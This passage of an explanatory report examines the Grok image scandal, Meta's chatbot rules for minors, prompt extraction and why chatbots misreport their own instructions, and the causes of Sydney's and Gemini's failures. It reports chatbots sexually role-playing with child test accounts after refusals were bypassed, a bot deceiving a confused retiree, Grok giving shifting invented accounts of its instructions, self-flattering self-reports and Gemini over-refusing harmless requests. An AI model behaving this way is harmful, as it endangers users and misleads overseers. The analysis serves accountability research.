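None of these counts could show whether xAI had failed to foresee the problem or had decided to accept it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse imagery, said in PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems.

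Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed over half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One said X's filters were poorly suited to catching such images, because X normally found abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, and a newly edited photograph would not match anything in it. Safety staff at X also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. If these accounts are right, the people who foresaw the risk worked at a different company from the one building the tool and could not stop it.

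xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI had dozens on similar work. (Vergnolle attributes this figure to internal documents, which makes it sound firmer than it is.) The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so a bigger one would not necessarily have worked on photo editing. Other important safety duties lay with a few senior leaders, three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* reports that none of them gave a reason. Their departures left xAI short of experienced people just before a risky launch, but are not evidence that they had objected to it.

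In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an unnamed former employee called safety "a dead org at xAI". In another passage, a source who was also unnamed attributed Grok's turn to sexual content partly to the company letting its safety team go, with little review left for its models. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led xAI's research and safety work, left in February 2026. By then, according to the Post, xAI was trying to hire more safety staff.

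Devin Kim's lawsuit is only indirect evidence about the sexualized images. Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him for raising concerns, left in September 2025, three months before the editing tools reached X. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, his concerns included discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that xAI was moving too fast to give safety testing enough weight, which would be relevant to the images if he can prove it.

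### Sexual content as company policy

In May 2025, xAI could say that somebody had broken its rules, but much of what preceded the image scandal involved staff following them. In spring 2025, the company asked employees who helped train Grok to sign a waiver, which the Post obtained, accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing material. xAI had originally told several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but two people said this had changed by summer. One of them, who worked on the image generator, was told that labeling AI-made nude images of people was fine. This person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

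The company's written instructions for other Grok products fit this account. The Post verified source code from Grok's website that contained instructions for Ani, an animated companion, to be sexual, jealous and possessive. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* also reports that the website exposed Ani's prompt. Two people said that Musk used meetings to promote a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

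This evidence shows that xAI chose to offer sexual content and trained Grok on it, but not that anyone approved undressing real people, let alone children. On January 14, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". But whether anyone at xAI wanted the result hardly matters if they had good reason to expect it, and the company had given every X user a photo editor after its own staff had seen the tool undress people for months.

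The controls that could have prevented the May prompt change would have done little here, because the image editor was a planned release. xAI needed to test before launch whether the editor would produce undressed images of real people, and it needed someone with the authority to block the release if the editor failed.

The extent of Musk's personal involvement is uncertain. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok depicted in such images, told the Post that Musk used to show her his messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for defiantly unconcerned with what others think. She has sued over the images and is in a custody dispute with him, so she has reasons to portray him badly. Her claim is also about Grok's general attitude, not the image editor.

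### The order of the restrictions

xAI's first response to press questions was "legacy media lies", Salvaggio reports. X's safety team then warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 8 or 9, X limited the image feature to paying users. Critics accused it of making money from the abuse. This reduced the number of people who could make requests but did not change which requests Grok would accept.

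On January 14, X announced a technical block meant to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block was meant to apply worldwide and to include paying users, according to the statement read out in PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream*. A second restriction covered creating such images on X and in the separate Grok app, but only where they were illegal. The Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the app.

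xAI introduced the block 16 days after launching the feature. Unless it had started work on the block before the launch, the company could probably have had it ready by delaying the launch a couple of weeks.

Musk said he was not aware of Grok making any naked images of minors. He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes the bug when "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets around this. Some users did look for ways around the safeguards, but if the former employee's estimate of 90% is anywhere near right, most people who wanted Grok to undress someone did not need to.

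### Investigations still open in late 2026

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026. It is examining the company's preparations as well as the images, because the duties listed on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), include carrying out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has sent X legally binding requests for information, but cannot investigate the separate Grok service for making illegal images because British law does not cover that.

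Ofcom also planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. On October 14, Ofcom announced that it was now deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company changed its systems. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The case remains open.

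The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Under EU law, X must assess the risks of its service each year and publish the results. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read the three reports X had produced and found that none assessed Grok, although it was built into the network. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Because X produced these reports itself, they are strong evidence of what it told regulators but weaker evidence of what its staff believed, given the warnings that former employees described to the Post.

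The attorneys general of 35 U.S. states and territories, including the District of Columbia, demanded that xAI let every X user control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. California opened an investigation in January. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

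On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued X, two companies that previously used the xAI name, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). Both states also allege that the companies misled the public about their protections. X's safety team replied the same day that X and Grok prohibit such images, that users had deliberately evaded the safeguards and that the company had since strengthened them, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Neither court has ruled. To prove that the weak safeguards were intentional, Virginia will probably need internal records showing who approved the December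 launch and what they had been told about the risk.

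## Meta's written rules for chatbots talking with minors

In August 2025 Reuters obtained the written chatbot standards of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The standards allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Reporters had already had such conversations using test accounts, but they had not reported that Meta's rules permitted them.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests

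The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's main assistant, and with companion characters that members of the public had built using Meta's tools. Journal reporters spent several months investigating after people familiar with the chatbots told them that staff in several departments were worried about sexual conversations with underage users. The reporters registered some of their Instagram accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, and in some conversations the tester began by stating an age and school grade.

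When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with these accounts and routinely worked the user's age into the story. It often refused at first or suggested something harmless, such as building a snowman, but the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. They also reviewed characters that Meta recommended as "popular". The vast majority would play out sexual scenarios with adults, and at least one presented itself as a 12-year-old.

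Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who want to spend hours manipulating the company's products. He had a point about frequency, because the Journal did not publish the share of conversations that turned sexual, so its tests cannot show how often a real 13-year-old would have one.

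But Meta's own testers had found much the same thing. In an internal note quoted by the Journal, an employee wrote that in multiple red-teaming examples the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts", even after the tester claimed to be 13. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) summarizes a WIRED report that Meta's contractors had also posed as minors to test rival chatbots, using more than 45,000 prompts in one round that ended in August 2025. Meta defended this as "responsible, industry-standard practice". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, disputed that such a large project with fake children's accounts was standard. Whether or not it was, it is hard to see why posing as a child would be a contrived way to test Meta AI if it is a sound way to test Gemini.

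After the Journal shared its findings with Meta, the company gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing. This limit roughly matched Meta's written rules, which allowed chatbots to engage in romance with a minor but not to describe sex.

### The Content Risk Standards

Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Journal's article and had since moved to Reuters, reported on the rules on August 14. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long, according to the Reuters article, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The standards marked the outer limit of what a chatbot could do, since acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even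 preferable". The document listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, as having approved it.

The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to praise a child's attractiveness. One of their sample replies was addressed to an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that they also prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Some of the sample replies they deemed acceptable for role-play with a minor stopped just short of describing such actions.

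Other sections of the rules allowed a chatbot to give a false treatment for cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could also write a paragraph arguing that one race was less intelligent than another, despite a general ban on hate speech.

The standards also placed no restrictions on a chatbot claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet a user. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had suffered a stroke and was becoming confused. A Meta character called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell on his way to catch a train there and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. Four months later, the same character was still suggesting dates to a Reuters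 reporter.

### Broken rules and faulty rules

The Journal's tests had found two kinds of fault that look alike in a transcript. Meta AI broke the standards, as Reuters later reported them, when it described sex to an account registered to a 13-year-old. Meta's red teaming had already detected failures of this kind. The other fault was in the standards themselves, which allowed chatbots to flirt with children, so a reviewer who applied them correctly would have passed a reply that only flirted.

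More testing can't fix that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers hold 1,000 conversations from children's accounts, and the chatbot turns romantic in 300 of them and sexually explicit in another 20. Reviewers who apply the standards count only the 20 explicit conversations as failures, a rate of 2%. If the company runs 100,000 conversations, it will measure that rate more precisely, but the romantic replies will still count as passes. Red teaming has the same limit if the testers' job is to make the chatbot break its rules.

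The standards may also have affected the chatbots' training. If contractors used the standards to rate answers during post-training, they would not have marked down a reply to a child for being romantic.

OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem with its flattering update. Its rules forbade sycophancy but it had no test for it, so adding one was a sensible remedy. Meta needed someone to read the rule, object, and have enough authority to get it changed. An automated reviewer that faithfully applied Meta's standards would have approved the flirting too. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, makes a related argument that AI cannot overcome flawed policies, in opposing Meta's plan to hand more of its risk assessments to AI.

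Meta kept the rules confidential, so outsiders could not object to them. Willison (2025) found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, since such documents are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot is supposed to behave. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes its Model Spec, so families suing over harm to ChatGPT users could quote it against the company.

### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the disputed examples were "erroneous" and conflicted with company policies, which prohibited sexualizing children and sexual role-play between adults and minors. He said such conversations with children should never have been allowed and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed those examples after Reuters asked about them, but it had not revised the other passages Reuters raised, and it declined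 to share the revised document.

Meta's confirmation is strong evidence because it embarrassed the company. The word "erroneous", which suggests a drafting mistake, needs more caution. The standards paired acceptable replies with unacceptable ones and set an age below which stricter wording applied, so somebody had evidently thought about where to draw the line. Still, an approver could well have missed a bad example in a document of over 200 pages. If another Meta policy already banned these conversations, the company had two conflicting sets of rules, and the people building the chatbots had the permissive one.

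Stone did not explain who had added the passages or how long they had been there, according to an article carried by TechYes. It is also unclear how closely the approvers had read them. The document doesn't show how extensively Meta applied it. A contractor may have used the sample replies to rate thousands of answers, or the samples may never have affected a model at all. Chatbots learn romantic dialogue from ordinary fiction, so Meta's might have flirted with children even if no rule had permitted it. The standards explain why a review could have allowed the behavior, but they don't prove what caused it.

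Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. The Journal's sources had said that at a 2023 hacker conference, Meta's chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals but also duller. They said product managers told staff that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give underage users access to chatbots that would engage in sexual fantasy. These allegations come from unnamed people, and Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

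### What the inquiries asked

Officials had begun writing to Meta before the standards became public. A letter of May 27, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), cited the Journal's tests and said that nearly a billion people were using Meta AI each month. After the Reuters report, officials turned to the company's decisions. On August 15, Hawley (2025), the Republican senator who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, announced an investigation and told Zuckerberg to preserve the relevant records. He asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect.

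Hawley gave Meta until September 19 to produce every draft and final version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, the red-team reports and anything prepared for senior leaders about the risks. He also asked for documents showing who decided to revise the rules and what changes Meta had made across its products. The drafts could show when the disputed passages first appeared and who commented on them, and the evaluator guidelines could show whether anyone had used those passages to judge a chatbot's replies.

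Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. In a later letter on the U.S. Senate website, he pointed out that Meta had revised the rules only after Reuters made them public.

### The New Mexico documents

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms and obtained employees' emails and messages through discovery. A court filing that quoted them became public on January 26, 2026.

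Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes objections from senior Meta staff. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market underage romantic characters to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

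The evidence about Zuckerberg's views is mixed. According to a February 2024 message, he thought explicit conversations should be off limits to at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. A meeting summary from the same month records that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. The filing cites no documents written by Zuckerberg himself, only other people's accounts of his views. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and argued that even its selection showed Zuckerberg giving the right instructions on explicit chatbots.

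The same March exchange also bears on Meta's claim that the disputed passages were a mistake. The employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. If that was the plan, a rule permitting romantic conversation with minors looks more like part of the product than a mistake. But the plan does not explain every disputed passage, because a company might intend a mild romance feature for 17-year-olds without wanting a chatbot to compliment an eight-year-old's body.

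At the trial in February, the computer scientist Damon McCoy testified that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). McCoy spoke as an expert witness interpreting the documents, not from work he had done at Meta. Even if his criticism of the testing is right, the rules would still have been at fault.

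### New limits for teenagers

After the Reuters report in August 2025, Meta changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as conversations about self-harm, according to The Decoder (2025). In October it announced new parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until an updated version was ready, according to a company statement in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

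The suspension applied worldwide but did not cover Meta AI, as Communicate's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* notes. Meta AI had role-played with accounts that the Journal presented as belonging to 13-year-olds. Teenagers could still use it, under revised standards that Meta had declined to show Reuters.

In March 2026 the New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The jury was deciding whether Meta had properly informed young users of the risks on its platforms, so its verdict did not settle who had approved the chatbot rules. In a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance and ruled against Meta on August 6.

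The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) discusses chatbots in only a few paragraphs and does not mention the Content Risk Standards. But Biedscheid did reject an argument much like the one Meta had made against the Journal. He observed that Meta had spent considerable time explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

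The judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. The ban covers both the romantic talk that the standards had allowed and the sexual talk they had forbidden. Meta must have the rule and also make its chatbots follow it. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Advocates hope other courts will issue similar orders, according to the Associated Press' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

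## Why a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence

Reuters learned Meta's rules for its chatbots by obtaining the document that contained them. People often try to learn a chatbot's instructions by asking the chatbot, which is quicker. Sometimes the answer reproduces the real instructions, as with Bing's Sydney prompt, but a chatbot can also make up an equally fluent answer.

### Where the answers come from

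A chatbot can repeat its system prompt because the model receives it along with the user's message. That input does not normally include how developers trained the model, or who recently edited the prompt and why. If a user asks about those things, the model will usually still give a plausible answer, because it works by predicting likely text.

The wording of the question shapes the answer. The AI Weirdness blogger asked ChatGPT to revisit its advice, supposedly given a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as a startup's chief executive. The blogger found ChatGPT "great at generating apologies" and complained that even journalists treat a chatbot's explanations of its behavior as meaningful.

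A chatbot that can search the web may also find news about itself and repeat it, as Grok 4 did in July 2025 when users asked for its surname.

### Grok's statements in May 2025

On May 14, Grok was bringing up South Africa in unrelated replies on X and also began to mention an instruction. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) describes a user who asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok answered, then wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". In a thread about YouTube Premium, it wrote that it had to accept this "based on the provided facts", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Stuns Users With Racially Charged Replies* (2025). These are the most informative of Grok's statements because neither user had asked about instructions.

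NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that when CNBC asked, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?", Grok replied that it "appears" to have received such an instruction. Several accounts got similar answers. Grok cited X posts and news reports about its own behavior, and suggested Musk's influence as the likely source because of his public statements, a guess that any reader of the same news could have made.

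By Thursday morning, Grok was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025), published the same morning, included a long reply to Fortune in which Grok wrote that xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the claim. In another reply, Grok wrote that training data was to blame and that xAI had given no such directive. As support, it linked to an NDTV article reporting that Grok had told users the opposite.

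After xAI published its explanation on Thursday evening, Grok blamed "some rogue employee", VentureBeat reports. A Rolling Stone writer asked whether the employee was Musk, and Grok answered, "I highly doubt it". Grok's answers about Musk reversed in little more than a day, apparently because the news had changed.

Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got the most detailed version, which Grok presented as its "verbatim" system prompt. Landymore reproduces the text in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. It includes instructions to accept the claim as real, acknowledge the issue's complexity and reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have invented it.

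The text fits Grok's behavior well, since the off-topic replies usually described the subject as complicated. But Grok could already find posts describing those replies, so an invented prompt would have fit too.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted the wording but thought the story was roughly right. He noticed that Grok's replies kept referring to a "Post Analysis". He suggested that a separate program had received the instruction and was passing its analysis of each post to Grok, so the instruction would not appear in Grok's own system prompt. This theory would also explain the phrase "provided facts". xAI's July fault later showed that other software could add instructions before a post reached the model. But Fraser's theory also relied on Grok's statements, and xAI's explanation mentioned only a change to the prompt of Grok's account on X.

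| What Grok wrote | What xAI later admitted |
|---|---|
| It had received an instruction about South Africa | Somebody had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI did not name |
| The instruction arrived on May 14 | Agreed |
| The instruction conflicted with its design | The change violated xAI's policies and values |
| It had to accept the claim as real and treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated | Never confirmed |
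| The instruction covered unrelated questions | Never confirmed, although Grok behaved that way |
| Its "creators at xAI" gave the order | xAI called the change unauthorized and named nobody |
| Musk's influence was the likely source | Never confirmed |
| Training data caused the replies | xAI blamed a changed prompt |

Grok was therefore right about the main point, but so were the computer scientists who suspected the prompt because Grok's behavior had changed so suddenly. xAI never published the altered text, so Kröger and Barkett (2025) could not use it as they had wanted in an experiment that September for *Don't Change My View*.

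### From reply to headline

Many outlets treated Grok's replies as evidence of its instructions. Nolan and Smith's headline accurately attributed the claim to Grok, but their summary called the reply an admission. Landymore's headline went further, although none of the Grok replies quoted in the article mentions Musk. Later in the article, Landymore warned that chatbots make things up and that Grok might be telling people what they wanted to hear. Vice wrote that Grok "knows it's being told to lie, and it doesn't want to", but there is no evidence for this.

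Platformer handled the same material better. It mentioned the text Tufekci had received, told readers not to trust any chatbot about its own instructions, and relied on xAI's statement to confirm that somebody had changed the prompt. The newsletter article *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quoted the alleged prompt but also called Grok "not a reliable reporter".

Grok also cited this coverage in its next answers. A reader who saw the claim in several articles and then in Grok's answers might have counted these as separate confirmations, even though the articles were quoting Grok.

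### Judging an extracted prompt

An extracted prompt is more credible when people who have not shared it with each other get the same wording in separate conversations, because a model that invents a prompt will usually word it differently each time.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested this idea on prompts they already knew. They trained a second model to judge each extraction by how well it agreed with other extractions of the same prompt. Its high-confidence judgments were right more than 90% of the time for most of the models they examined, and about 80% for Alpaca-7B.

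Matching exact wording is much stronger evidence of a hidden instruction than a repeated general claim. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an observer starts out thinking a hidden instruction is as likely as not. After a day of news coverage, Grok might claim "I was told to say this" in 90% of conversations if the instruction exists and in 60% if it does not. Hearing the claim raises the probability only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. If instead two strangers get the same 40-word paragraph, which would happen 80% of the time with a real prompt and 2% of the time with an invented one, the probability rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.02), or about 98%. More repetitions of the general claim add little, because the same news stories may have prompted all of them.

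In May, Grok used the phrases "accept as real" and "racially motivated" with several users, including some who had not asked about its instructions. The Decoder also reports several such replies. The instruction probably contained something like those phrases, but the replies do not establish that it matched the full paragraph Tufekci received.

Even when a chatbot gives many users the same account of its instructions, word for word, the account can be false. A chatbot with web search may find a forged prompt online and give every user the same copy. If the company has set the randomness very low, the same question may produce the same invention each time. A model can also learn a false statement about itself in training and repeat it consistently. In *Just Ask* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues questioned 41 commercial models and found that 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.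 Six of the 11 never gave the right one, however the researchers asked. *Just Ask* acknowledges that, without a known prompt to compare against, consistency "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy".

Comparing the chatbot's account with a published prompt is a better check. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the one xAI had published, where 1 is a perfect match. A difference doesn't prove the extraction wrong, because the company may have edited the prompt since publishing it. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet lacked three sentences of a version Anthropic had published nine days earlier and had one new sentence. The differences were the same in several languages, so the researchers suspected that Anthropic had updated the prompt.

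Outsiders can also test whether a prompt predicts behavior, ideally behavior that nobody has reported yet. Kröger and Barkett used a statistical method that compares a model's answers to the same questions under two prompts. A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measures the gap between the two groups. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. They tested the method on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian outlook. It detected the change in all 37 comparisons that included one and raised no false alarms in the other 13.

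The test on Grok used only one rewritten prompt, and the method is so sensitive that a typo in a prompt can trigger it. It also shows only that the answers changed, not what the new instruction was. But someone with access to the same model could give it a suspected prompt and check whether its answers matched the public chatbot's.

Company confirmation usually settles whether the text is real. The company confirmed the February instruction about Musk and Trump, and several users had found its exact wording, but the company never confirmed the May paragraph.

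### Research on models' self-descriptions

Copying a prompt is easier than explaining behavior, and recent research suggests that models explain their own behavior poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine behavioral evaluations on 12 model entries from six laboratories, with some models entered twice, once with extra reasoning and once without. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or professional subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

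The average correlation across all the evaluations was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the researchers gave them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models' answers apparently reflected something about how AI assistants behave, but little that was specific to each model. The newest large models did no better.

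The models also described themselves favorably, predicting rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So a company that asks its chatbot whether it flatters users should expect a reassuring answer.

Other studies offer some support for models' accounts of themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models that had learned an unstated rule in training could sometimes describe it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept one modest case of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. They reject another case, in which a model described how it had written a creative piece.

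*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can report accurately on their internal states, but do so inconsistently. It adds that even a correct answer may not come from self-examination. For example, a model may call itself "a transformer-based language model" simply because its developers trained it to.

Even the reasoning that some chatbots display can leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning traces mentioned them. In psychology experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

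### Who wrote the instruction

Even a perfectly extracted prompt normally does not include its author's name, the reviewer's comments or the reason for the latest edit. In February, users found the line about Musk and Trump, but the claim that an employee had acted alone came from Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder. Checking that claim would take change records, internal messages or testimony.

Nolan and Smith asked xAI who had the authority to tell Grok to accept the claim about South Africa, but had received no answer when their article appeared. Grok's phrase "my creators at xAI" could not show who had that authority, because Grok could have written it whether Musk had dictated the instruction, a manager had approved it or one engineer had typed it in at 3:15 in the morning.

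## Why the same behavior can have several causes inside a company

Anyone who can't trust a chatbot's account of its instructions has to reason from its behavior. This is hard because different decisions inside a company can produce the same behavior. People have disputed the causes of failures in Bing's Sydney persona, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and only the dispute over Claude has come close to being settled.

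### Whether Sydney had training from human feedback

In February 2023 many people wondered why Bing insulted its users when ChatGPT, also built on an OpenAI model, rarely did. One theory that spread online was that Microsoft had received an unfinished GPT-4, trained it hastily on sample dialogues and put it into Bing without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used on ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train the model toward the kind they prefer.

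Sydney's behavior fitted the theory. It repeated itself, as models without RLHF commonly do, and its conversations tended to get worse once they turned hostile, whereas ChatGPT usually recovered. Microsoft's descriptions of its work also fitted. *Building the New Bing*, a post by Ribas, explained in detail how Bing supplied search results to the model, but it did not mention RLHF. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible AI engineering, referred only to "fine-tuning", which can mean almost any further training. On March 1, Parakhin tweeted that Bing's new choice of conversation styles relied partly on "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", and supporters of the theory took this to mean that RLHF was new to Bing.

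These clues are weak, since a company may leave a training method out of a blog post because most readers would find it dull. Ribas wrote that OpenAI had shared the model the previous summer and that there had been "several months in the lab", whereas the theory assumed a rush because ChatGPT had come out only ten weeks before Bing.

The insults had other possible causes. In late February, Microsoft introduced tags that marked which parts of the model's input came from the user, from search results or from its own earlier replies. Without these tags, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023), the model sometimes confused its own statements with the user's. A model that made this mistake might continue an angry user's side of the argument, even after RLHF.

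In a Communications of the ACM column, Marcus listed five possible explanations for the insults users received from Microsoft's chatbot, four of them from Narayanan. Microsoft might have released the model with no protection. It might have had a filter but found it too annoying for a search engine, or switched it off during the preview to learn what could go wrong. It might have expected carefully written instructions to be enough. Marcus added that Microsoft might have reused RLHF from an older model and found that it didn't work on the new one. Users would have received the same insults in all five cases, but the company would have been reckless in some and only mistaken in others.

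The best evidence against the theory came in late 2023, when Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4. Hundreds of workers asked the model questions and chose the better of two answers. But the account relied heavily on Microsoft executives and doesn't establish that this work came before the February launch. The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had urged more training doesn't settle the question either, since a model that needs more training may already have had some.

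The dispute remains open because Sydney's behavior shows only that its training did not make it reliably polite. Dated training records could show whether that training included RLHF. If it did not, someone would still need emails or testimony to find out whether managers had refused to allow time for it, OpenAI had withheld its methods, or engineers had thought the step unnecessary.

### Gemini's images of people

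Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks its pictures had gone viral, including some of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the chatbot as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant attempt that had gone wrong.

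Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw search and advertising, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

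The critics were partly right about the historical images, since Raghavan admitted that Google had a deliberate policy of varying the people in its pictures. But he denied that the company had wanted inaccurate history. No one can tell from the pictures alone whether that was true, because a team could have produced the same image of a Black Viking either by trying to rewrite history or by forgetting to account for it.

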